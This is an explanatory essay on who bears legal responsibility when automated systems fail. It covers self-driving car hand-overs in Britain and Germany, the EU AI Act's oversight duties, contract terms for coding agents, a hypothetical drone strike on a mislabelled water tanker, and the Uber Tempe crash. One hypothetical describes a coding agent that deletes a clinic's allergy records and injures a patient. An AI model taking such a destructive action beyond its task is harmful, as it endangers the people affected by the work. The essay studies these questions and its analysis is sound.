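German law does not excuse the driver in this way. Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften* reproduces the relevant provisions of the Road Traffic Act as worded before a 2026 amendment. Anyone who activates a Level 3 feature and uses it to control the car counts as its driver, even while the car steers itself. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to resume control without delay when the system prompts a takeover, or when the driver notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the feature no longer hold. According to a Bundestag document, "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, which depends on the facts of each case.

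In Germany, a car's keeper, usually the owner, is liable without fault for injuries and damage that the car's operation causes, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. A software failure is generally no defence. The law also presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves that he or she took proper care. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. For automated driving, the cap on liability for personal injury is €10 million, double the usual amount.

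This protects bystanders about as well as the British rule but protects the driver less, because the keeper's strict liability generally does not cover people who were operating the vehicle when they were hurt. A driver who was permissibly looking away when the car failed may therefore have to sue the manufacturer.

A Level 4 car needs no driver, so German law gives some of the driver's duties to a "technical supervisor", a person outside the car who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres. When the car stops because it cannot continue, the car proposes a way forward and the supervisor decides. The car must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor orders it. Supervisors are liable if they negligently breach their duties, but the victim has to prove that they did. The keeper remains strictly liable, and must also maintain the car and check it every day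 before it sets off.

Making insurers pay first also has a weakness. The parliamentary researchers report that German insurers often fail to recover their money from manufacturers, because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data.

### One hand-over under both laws

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 90 km/h while the person behind the wheel reads. At second 0, thick smoke from a burning lorry drifts across the road ahead. The self-driving feature is not approved for such conditions, but the car has not detected the smoke. The person sees the smoke and keeps reading. At second 5, the car alerts the person that they must take over within ten seconds. An attentive person could take over by second 9, but this person finishes the page first and takes the wheel at second 12.

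| Time of crash | Britain: can the person be prosecuted for the driving? | Germany: has the person breached the duty to resume control? |
|---|---|---|
| Second 3, before the demand | No | Probably, because the smoke was obvious |
| Second 8, during the ten seconds | No | Probably, because of the smoke, but not because of the demand alone |
| Second 11, during the ten seconds | No | Yes, because an attentive driver would have taken over |
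| Second 13, after the person takes the wheel | Yes, if the person then drives carelessly | Yes, because the person took over late |
| Second 17, if the person never responds | Yes, unless the car failed to cope safely | Yes |

In Britain, criminal responsibility moves to the person when they take control, or at second 15 if they do nothing. In Germany, the duty to resume control can arise at second 0, long before the car requests it. The British rule is easier to apply, since a court can compare two times in a log. It also fits the evidence that people who have stopped driving are slow to notice trouble. But it gives a person who has seen the smoke little legal reason to act on it. The German rule keeps the person as an additional safeguard, but a court must decide afterwards what was obvious to someone who was legally allowed to be reading at the time.

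For a pedestrian, the exact second matters less. The German keeper's insurer is liable throughout. The British insurer must pay for a crash at second 3, 8 or 11, and at second 13 if the car's earlier driving was part of the cause. If it wasn't, the pedestrian has to claim against the driver in the ordinary way. The British insurer's liability at second 17 is less clear. The 2018 Act defines "driving itself" as a mode in which nobody controls the car or needs to monitor it, and an insurer might argue that a car whose demand has expired no longer qualifies. The pedestrian could reply that a self-driving car must be able to cope when nobody responds to the demand.

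A driverless Level 4 car would deal with the smoke by stopping somewhere safe. Suppose it then proposes continuing along the hard shoulder, the supervisor approves without checking the camera, and the car hits a firefighter. Under German law, the keeper is liable for the injury and the supervisor may be liable for negligence. Under the British Act, the licensed operator would have to answer to the regulator for how it handled the problem.

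### What is in force in December 2026

Much of the British scheme does not yet apply. The insurer rule has been in force since April 2021, but it covers only cars on an official list, and that list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), was still empty in May 2026. The user-in-charge's immunity is not in force. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, which ministers published in draft in June 2026.

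Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the part of the 2024 Act on permits for automated taxis and buses took effect in May 2026. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" to market cars that the government has not listed or authorised. The rest of the regulations should follow in late 2027.

London's first robotaxi service, which Uber and the British company Wayve launched in September 2026, does not use the new permits. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that the cars have ordinary private hire licences, which legally require a human driver. Mondaq's *Autonomous Taxis Move One Step Closer In London* adds that this driver keeps legal responsibility for the journey.

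A passenger injured in one of these cars may be unable to use the insurer rule. Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) suggests that the rule would appear not to apply in most cases where a safety driver has to monitor the car, though this also depends on the car's operating mode and what the driver is required to do. If the rule does not apply, the victim may need to show, for example, that the driver had a reasonable opportunity to prevent the crash and missed it. The safety driver has to watch the machine and step in immediately, a job that the 2024 Act rules out for authorised cars.

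Germany has allowed Level 3 driving since 2017 and Level 4 driving in approved areas since 2021. A further amendment simplifies the law's terms for automated driving. The lower house passed it in March 2026, and the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) records the upper house's consent in May. But few cars operate under these laws. In April 2026, no Level 4 vehicle had a regular operating permit, only trial permits. Mercedes-Benz and BMW, the only carmakers with approved Level 3 systems, announced early in the year that they would drop the systems, which cost too much and attracted too few customers.

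### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires human supervision, which the British Act tries to make unnecessary. Under Article 14, providers, the companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems or sell them under their own name, must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though there are exceptions for uses such as border control.

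Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies.

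For a bank that uses a credit-scoring program, this means the developer must design the program so that its scores can be questioned, and the bank must give its loan officer the power and training to question them. A bank that expects an officer to approve 200 decisions an hour may therefore be in breach, even if the officer never complains. Neither article imposes a duty on the officer or determines who must compensate an applicant whom the bank wrongly rejects. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

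Neither duty applies yet. The rules were due to cover high-risk systems in areas such as credit and recruitment from August 2026, but an amendment that year, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act largely do not cover cars. The German parliamentary researchers write that the Act classifies autonomous driving systems as high-risk and imposes strict documentation duties on their makers. But for vehicles under EU type-approval law, the Act leaves such requirements to future vehicle regulations and does not apply either article directly.

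### Does requiring a human help?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), reviewed 41 policies that require some form of human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. They accept wrong recommendations, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the result worse. Requiring oversight therefore makes a flawed algorithm easier to defend without making it safe. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on that official rather than on the agency that bought the algorithm or the company that built it.

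Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price, criticises the idea that adding a human combines the strengths of people and machines. Lists like the one Fitts drew up in 1951 rest on the same hope. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that the combination often has the weaknesses of both, because the hand-over and the interface create new errors. They add that legislators rarely say what the human is for. A person may be there to correct errors, explain decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, slow the process down or take the blame. Someone whose real function is to take the blame is what the anthropologist Madeleine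 Elish calls a moral crumple zone, absorbing responsibility for a system they barely control.

The experiments on automation bias and on quality inspectors support the claim that people often supervise badly. They are weaker evidence for removing the supervisor, because average scores on a repetitive task reveal little about cases where a person knows something the machine does not, as the shift supervisor at the Israeli dairy did. A person can add the most in such cases.

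Human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. A rejected loan applicant may want to explain that a missed payment was the bank's mistake, and a program may have no field for that. Someone who can listen and has the authority to change the decision is valuable to that applicant even if the bank's overall accuracy stays the same. Crootof, Kaminski and Price would keep people in these systems, but they want the law to state each person's role and to regulate the whole system so that the person can perform it.

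The AI Act answers part of Green's objection by placing its duties on the provider and the deployer. If the dosing program on the ward came under Article 14, its maker would have to explain why the nurse's screen left out the patient's weight. But the article does not set a test of whether overseers catch mistakes, and Green wants that evidence before an agency adopts a system. A provider could supply the evidence by publishing the results of tests with planted errors. Without it, a regulator can check that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but cannot check whether oversight protects anyone.

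### Liability by contract

Companies can also decide who pays without legislation. In 2015, Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz, more narrowly, accepted responsibility for crashes that Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, caused while engaged, but drivers who ignored a demand to take over remained responsible. In 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses from accidents during automated parking in China and told owners to claim from the company instead of their insurers.

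Such promises put the cost of a crash on the party that can fix the software, and they reassure buyers who would not pay for a feature that might bankrupt them. But their value depends on their conditions. A promise that covers a crash "while the system is engaged" may be worth little if the system disengages two seconds before impact. A statement to journalists may also not bind the company unless the contract of sale or the warranty repeats it.

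Contracts for software agents mostly put responsibility on the user. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use told users to check output before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. The terms limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, makes users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them.

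Vendors have a reasonable case for this, because they cannot know whether a folder contains holiday photographs or a company's accounts, while the user can choose what the agent may access and keep a backup. The arrangement is less reasonable when it relies on the user approving the agent's actions. A programmer who approves 990 of 1,000 commands may have agreed to a duty to review them that few people could perform well all day. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. Since 2023, for example, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims over the output, provided they use the built-in safeguards.

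These contracts do not bind an injured person who did not agree to them. Suppose a freelance programmer uses an agent to maintain a clinic's database, the agent deletes the allergy records, and a patient has a severe reaction to a drug. The patient can sue the clinic, the freelancer and the vendor, and a $100 limit in the vendor's terms does not apply to that claim. The vendor may have a right to recover its losses from the freelancer, but if the freelancer has no money, the vendor bears them. The terms can still affect the patient's case, because a clear warning to users is some evidence that the vendor took care.

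Legislators also restrict what liability companies can exclude. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot use a contract or notice to escape liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The 2018 Act stops motor insurers from excluding their duty to pay first, except in the cases involving altered or outdated software. The EU's new Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from using contracts to exclude liability to people injured by their defective products. A contract also cannot transfer criminal liability. A German driver who keeps reading after the car signals them to take over may still face prosecution, even if the carmaker has promised to pay every claim.

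## Assigning responsibility in a military chain of command

Soldiers may lawfully kill in war, so a death alone doesn't show that anyone committed a crime. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law on conduct in armed conflict, forbids attacks on civilians and requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets.

A hypothetical strike shows who may be held responsible when a weapon with automated functions leads people to break these rules. During a war abroad, a US drone searches a district for rocket launchers. A program labels a water tanker as a launcher, with 91% confidence. The operator, a lieutenant, sees the label, the percentage and a grainy image, and has 40 seconds before the vehicle enters a village. The lieutenant approves the target, and the missile kills the driver and five people waiting for water. A colonel had ordered the squadron to use the program in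 that district. A private company had built the program, and testers had tried it on a desert range with no tankers.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop.

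The directive also requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. In the tanker case, the lieutenant operated the weapon, the colonel directed its use, and some higher headquarters authorised it. All three have this duty, but the directive doesn't divide the blame among them if they fail. It is an internal policy, so the Department can discipline people who breach it, but the victims' families can't sue under it.

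Weapons that select and engage targets by themselves need approval from senior officials twice. Before development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon will stay within the time and area the commander intended, and that if it cannot, it will stop or get further input from the operator. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 revision added a flowchart of these decisions and a working group to help programmes through them, but no major new limits.

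The program that mislabelled the tanker would not have needed this review. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects each target, even when software finds, identifies and ranks the candidates. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt unless they have a mode in which they can select and attack targets by themselves. No senior official had to examine this weapon because the lieutenant had to approve its targets. The exemption makes sense if operators can check the label, but a lieutenant with a grainy image and 40 seconds probably can't. Requirements for testing and legal review still apply.

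According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. The deadline was 3 September, so anyone applying the directive in December 2026 should first confirm whether a new version has replaced the 2023 one. An investigator also needs to know which version applied when the weapon entered service and which on the day of the strike.

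US targeting doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision under which AI would start actions while humans monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". This assurance is about current practice, which the Department can change more easily than a rule. If the drone in the example could fire unless the lieutenant stopped it, it would count as an autonomous weapon and normally need the senior review.

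### The operator

The lieutenant is unlikely to be guilty of a war crime, because the relevant crime is attacking civilians deliberately and the lieutenant believed the tanker was a rocket launcher. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. The United States isn't a member of the court and would try the lieutenant, if at all, under its own military code, which punishes dereliction of duty even when the cause is simple neglect.

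A court-martial would ask what a reasonable officer would have done with the same information in the same 40 seconds. If the image plainly showed people queuing with buckets, approving the strike was at least negligent. If it showed only a blurred rectangle, and the squadron had taught its operators to trust the labels, it is hard to say what duty the lieutenant neglected. The court should also ignore what became clear later. In 1948, an American military tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly, though wrongly, judged it necessary on the information he had.

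Human Rights Watch's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) argues that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap in both criminal and civil law, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow makes a related argument about moral blame. But much of this gap exists without automation. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, after the people tracking an aid worker's car decided it was carrying a bomb. The Air Force's inspector general found errors but no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

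Software can widen the gap by making an operator's mistake easier to excuse. A person who misreads a video has to explain the misreading, but the lieutenant can point to a label marked 91%. That explanation may be fair, but it shifts the inquiry to people who were nowhere near the strike.

### Command responsibility, element by element

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of a subordinate's crime without having ordered it. In 1998, in a case about the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out the doctrine's three elements: a superior-subordinate relationship, knowledge or reason to know of the crime, and a failure to prevent or punish it.

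The superior-subordinate relationship depends on effective control, which the tribunal defined as the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. The colonel has this control over the lieutenant and, in one sense, even more over the program, because it will always switch off on command. But a subordinate in this doctrine is a person who commits a crime, and a program can't commit one because it has no intent. The lieutenant made an honest mistake, so no one else committed a crime for which the colonel could answer. This is the main reason the doctrine of command responsibility fits badly, and it would still apply if the colonel had been grossly careless.

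The people who determine how a weapon behaves may also be outside the commander's authority. A United Nations transcript records a speaker at talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva explaining that the people who control a system may not be the same people as those in the broader chain of command. Suppose an engineer at the company chose the confidence level at which the program reports a launcher. The colonel may be unable to give that engineer an order, let alone punish them.

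The second element is knowledge. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that commanders had reason to know of crimes if they had information that should have alerted them. The ICC's statute is stricter with military commanders because it also covers those who should have known. Under both standards, the knowledge must concern crimes. If the colonel had read a report that the program mistook another tanker for a launcher, the colonel would have known about a technical fault rather than a crime. A court would have to stretch the doctrine to treat repeated faults as notice of a crime.

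The duty to prevent applies to a machine fairly well, because a commander can withdraw the machine or restrict where it operates. The duty to punish doesn't apply at all, because retraining a classifier repairs it without condemning anyone's conduct. Even with human subordinates, establishing what a commander should have done can be hard. In 2018, the ICC's appeals judges acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate troops in another country.

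Courts or legislators could treat the weapon like a subordinate. This would give commanders a strong reason to monitor it, but would mean convicting them of failing to prevent a crime that nobody committed. A separate offence of negligently supervising a weapon would describe the commander's fault more accurately.

Command responsibility does apply when a person uses the machine to commit a crime. Suppose the lieutenant recognised the tanker, approved the strike anyway and cited the label as an excuse. If the colonel found out and suppressed the report, all three elements would be present, whether or not the weapon contained a classifier.

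### The commander's own order

Commanders also answer directly for what they order. Suppose the colonel has read the report about the other tanker, knows that the district's only well attracts tankers all day, and sends the drone there without warning the operators. The colonel's fault is then a reckless order rather than a failure to control somebody else, so a prosecutor can leave command responsibility aside and ask what the colonel knew when giving the order.

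Courts differ on how much a commander must have known. The Yugoslavia tribunal could convict someone of ordering a crime if they knew that carrying out the order was substantially likely to lead to it. It also accepted that a reckless attack on civilians could count as a wilful one. The ICC's statute normally requires intent, or awareness that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events. It is usually read as excluding recklessness. The same order to search near the well might therefore be a war crime in one court and not in another.

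Responsibility is harder to assign when the program is used repeatedly. Suppose the colonel knows that 3% of the program's labels are wrong and that the operators catch none of these errors. Each strike then has a 3% chance of hitting the wrong vehicle, but the chance of at least one wrong strike in 100 is 95% (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). A court's view of the risk would depend on whether it considered one strike or the whole campaign. War crimes law developed around particular attacks, so a prosecutor would find it hard to rely on the 95% figure. The directive's duty of care is not limited to particular attacks, and the Department could discipline a colonel who ignored the error rate.

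### Those who tested and approved the weapon

The testers could have prevented the deaths by borrowing a water tanker, yet criminal law hardly applies to them. People who help others commit a war crime are guilty only if they know about the crime or, at the ICC, usually only if they mean to assist it. Forgetting to include tankers in the tests is negligence at worst. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to review whether new weapons are lawful, but this duty belongs to the state, not to the reviewer. The United States isn't a party to it and reviews weapons under its own policy.

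In practice, testers and approving officials answer to their superiors, to inspectors general and to legislators. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), would give those overseers more to ask about. Under the draft, states should test weapons in realistic simulations, take measures against automation bias, review any later change that significantly affects how the weapon identifies targets, and make sure that the chain of command understands the weapon's limits.

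The last of these measures would also affect the colonel. If the training had covered which vehicles the program confuses, the colonel could not credibly claim ignorance. If the testers never discovered the problem, the colonel has a good excuse, and the testers should explain why they missed it. If the company updated the classifier a month before the strike and nobody reviewed the change, investigators should question whoever released the update to the squadron.

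### The state

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under the law of state responsibility, a state must make reparation when conduct attributable to it breaches an international obligation. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it even when they exceed their orders. The United States therefore could not defend itself by saying that the program chose the tanker. In 2022, the UN expert group agreed that states bear responsibility for wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

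Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaches any obligation. Some think attackers violate the ban on attacking civilians only if they meant to hit civilians or failed to take feasible precautions. Others think a state is in breach whenever it deliberately fires at people who turn out to be civilians, whatever its forces believed. On the first view, the case depends on whether the United States did everything feasible to verify the target. The gap in the tests and the poor image would then be evidence against the state, even if each person involved had done an adequate job. State responsibility is better suited to the problem of many hands than criminal law is, because nobody has to find one person who was sufficiently at fault.

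State responsibility is hard to enforce. Victims' families generally can't bring an international claim, and an international court can hear one from their government only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. They settled in 1996, with the United States agreeing to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

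In a 2016 article, Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could do things that look like war crimes, such as sinking a cruise ship, without any person acting intentionally or recklessly. To make states pay more reliably, she proposed that international law recognise "war torts", serious violations of IHL for which a state would be liable even if nobody is criminally guilty. She modelled this on domestic law, where the same death can lead to a prosecution, a claim for damages, or both. In 2022, she extended the proposal to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

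Under the broader 2022 version, the tanker families would need to prove only that an American strike caused the deaths. The government would then have a financial reason to test its programs on tankers, and prosecutors would not have to treat an honest mistake as a crime for the families to get some recognition. This version also avoids a problem with the first, which would make states pay more readily for harm done by autonomous weapons than by other weapons. States might then avoid autonomous weapons even where those weapons made fewer mistakes than people do.

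The main objection to Crootof's proposal is that the states with the most to pay would have to agree to it. A rich state might also treat compensation as a routine cost and leave the program unchanged. A tribunal would also need evidence from a battlefield that one side controls. The proposal still fits the tanker case better than command responsibility does, because it doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind.

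### The manufacturer, and the defences in American courts

Without such a scheme, the families might turn to American courts. A suit against the government would almost certainly fail. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the United States for negligence, but it excludes claims arising from the military's combatant activities in wartime and claims arising in a foreign country. The remaining potential defendant is the company that built the program.

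*Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case, gave military contractors a defence of their own. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, as the military's contract required. The Court held that state law can't make a supplier liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers it knew of.

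Lower courts later gave contractors much wider protection in war zones, but the U.S. Supreme Court cut it back by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). The case arose from a 2016 attack at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where a Taliban operative employed through the contractor Fluor blew himself up, killing five people and wounding 17. The Army's investigation found Fluor primarily responsible because it had supervised him poorly, contrary to instructions. Winston Hencely, a soldier who was badly injured, sued the company. An appeals court blocked the suit, holding that federal law bars such claims when a contractor is working within the military's combatant activities, even if it disobeyed orders.

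The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the exception for combatant activities protects the government's own combat decisions and covers contractors only where their conduct can fairly be treated as the military's own. The justices did not decide whether Fluor was liable, and sent the case back to the lower courts. They also repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. The manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature, because nothing in the contract prevented it from including one.

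The liability of the company that made the drone's program depends largely on who chose the training images. If the Air Force specified them, the company has a strong defence, provided it delivered what the Air Force ordered and warned that the images included no tankers. If the Air Force asked only for a program that finds 95% of launchers, the company chose the images, as in the air-conditioner example. Software buyers often specify performance and leave the method to the supplier, so this second situation may be common.

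The families would face other obstacles. Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner sued the government and companies that built the Vincennes's air-defence system, but a federal appeals court in California dismissed the suit in 1992. The court reasoned that making the companies pay would create a duty of care towards people the military harms in combat, and that Congress had meant to exclude such a duty. *Hencely* weakens this reasoning but doesn't remove the difficulty, because the military itself decided to fire at the tanker. The families would have to show that the company's work was defective without asking the court to judge the lieutenant's decision. The government could also withhold the program's test results as state secrets.

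### Who answers, according to the UN talks

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. They agree that machines can't be responsible. The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems provided that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". States would have to ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command, and have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have violated international humanitarian law. In the tanker case, the United States would have to investigate the strike, but the families could receive only a report because the draft's section on accountability didn't mention compensation.

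The main dispute is whether existing law is enough. The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reports that the United States and Russia, among others, oppose a new binding treaty because they think existing law is enough. Other states want new rules to close gaps in accountability. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the March session, argues that people can meaningfully answer for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. This is a useful reply to a draft that holds the chain of command accountable, since the lieutenant is in that chain but may have had almost no influence over the strike.

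The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented the report to the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties and confirmed that it includes measures on responsibility and accountability. At the same meeting, Russia's delegate insisted that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

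The group reached consensus partly by cutting the text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it, and the final version no longer refers to design and development or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. For assigning responsibility, the loss of traceability is probably the most serious. Without a record of which version of the program produced the label and what the lieutenant saw, an inquiry may be unable to determine whether the operator, the tester or the company was responsible. Turkey also said shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, that "must" in the text only reflects obligations states already have.

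The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reports that states instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. A ban on unpredictable weapons would make it easier to hold commanders to account, because a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will attack lacks the knowledge that most of the criminal rules require.

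## Investigating a failure and recording who decided what

If the squadron in the tanker strike recorded only "target approved", an inquiry would have to rely on the lieutenant's memory and the company's account of its program to find out what the screen had shown.

### What a record has to contain

To trace responsibility for a shared decision, an investigator needs to know which software version was running, which functions were active, and which safeguards someone had switched off. The record should also show what the machine detected, what it displayed, what it prompted the person to do, and what the person did. These events need timestamps from a single clock so that the investigator can tell whether a warning came early enough to help the person avoid a mistake.

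UN Regulation 157, published by UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, sets a binding rule of this kind for automated lane-keeping systems, which are Level 3 features. Each car must have a data recorder that logs when the system starts and stops, and whether the driver pressed a button or overrode the system by steering, braking or accelerating. The recorder must also log each demand for the driver to take over and the reason for it, emergency manoeuvres, serious failures and collisions. Every entry includes the date and time, and investigators must be able to identify the software version. The data must survive a crash, and the manufacturer must protect them against tampering.

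Such a log would usually show whether the time to take over had run out, which is the main question under the British Act. It would be less useful for deciding whether the driver could have prevented the crash. The regulation doesn't require the recorder to keep what the sensors detected, how the software classified it, what else the display showed, or where the driver was looking. Times are recorded to the nearest second, with an accuracy of one second either way. If two events share a timestamp, the recorder must preserve their order but doesn't have to record the interval between them.

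The recorder's purpose explains some of these gaps. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that the recorder's main purposes were to monitor safety and show when the system was in control, though others could also use the data to decide liability.

The UN's vehicle forum went further on 24 June 2026, when it adopted a regulation for driverless systems that also requires a data recorder, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). An April draft described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) required images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. The drafters amended the recording specifications again in June, so the adopted text may give a different interval. Images would show an investigator what was on the road, but not how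 the software interpreted it.

In CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), European parts suppliers object that keeping non-essential data would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle designs. The objection is reasonable when applied to storing everything a car's sensors collect, but much weaker when applied to storing a few seconds of data around a crash.

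Drivers may also need the data, for instance to prove that they were not in control. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* states that the car's display should show when someone switched the feature on or off, though data protection rules may restrict access to the exact times.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

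*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from data recorded by the car, which kept far more than Regulation 157 requires. The data included every change in how the software classified the pedestrian and a video of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
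|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts no conflict | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle; still predicts no conflict | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
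| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Begins to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system detected Herzberg early enough but failed to predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no direction of travel. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk unless it consistently classified them as pedestrians. Uber trained its operators to expect such people, so it knew they were a hazard.

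Uber had designed the one-second delay to prevent violent braking at false alarms. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if this could still avoid the collision, not merely to lessen the impact. It gave no alert when the delay began, so Vasquez had 0.2 seconds' warning.

### Whether the operator could have stopped the car

Nobody could have reacted to the alert in time, and *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The streetlights were bright enough to see by, and nothing blocked the view.

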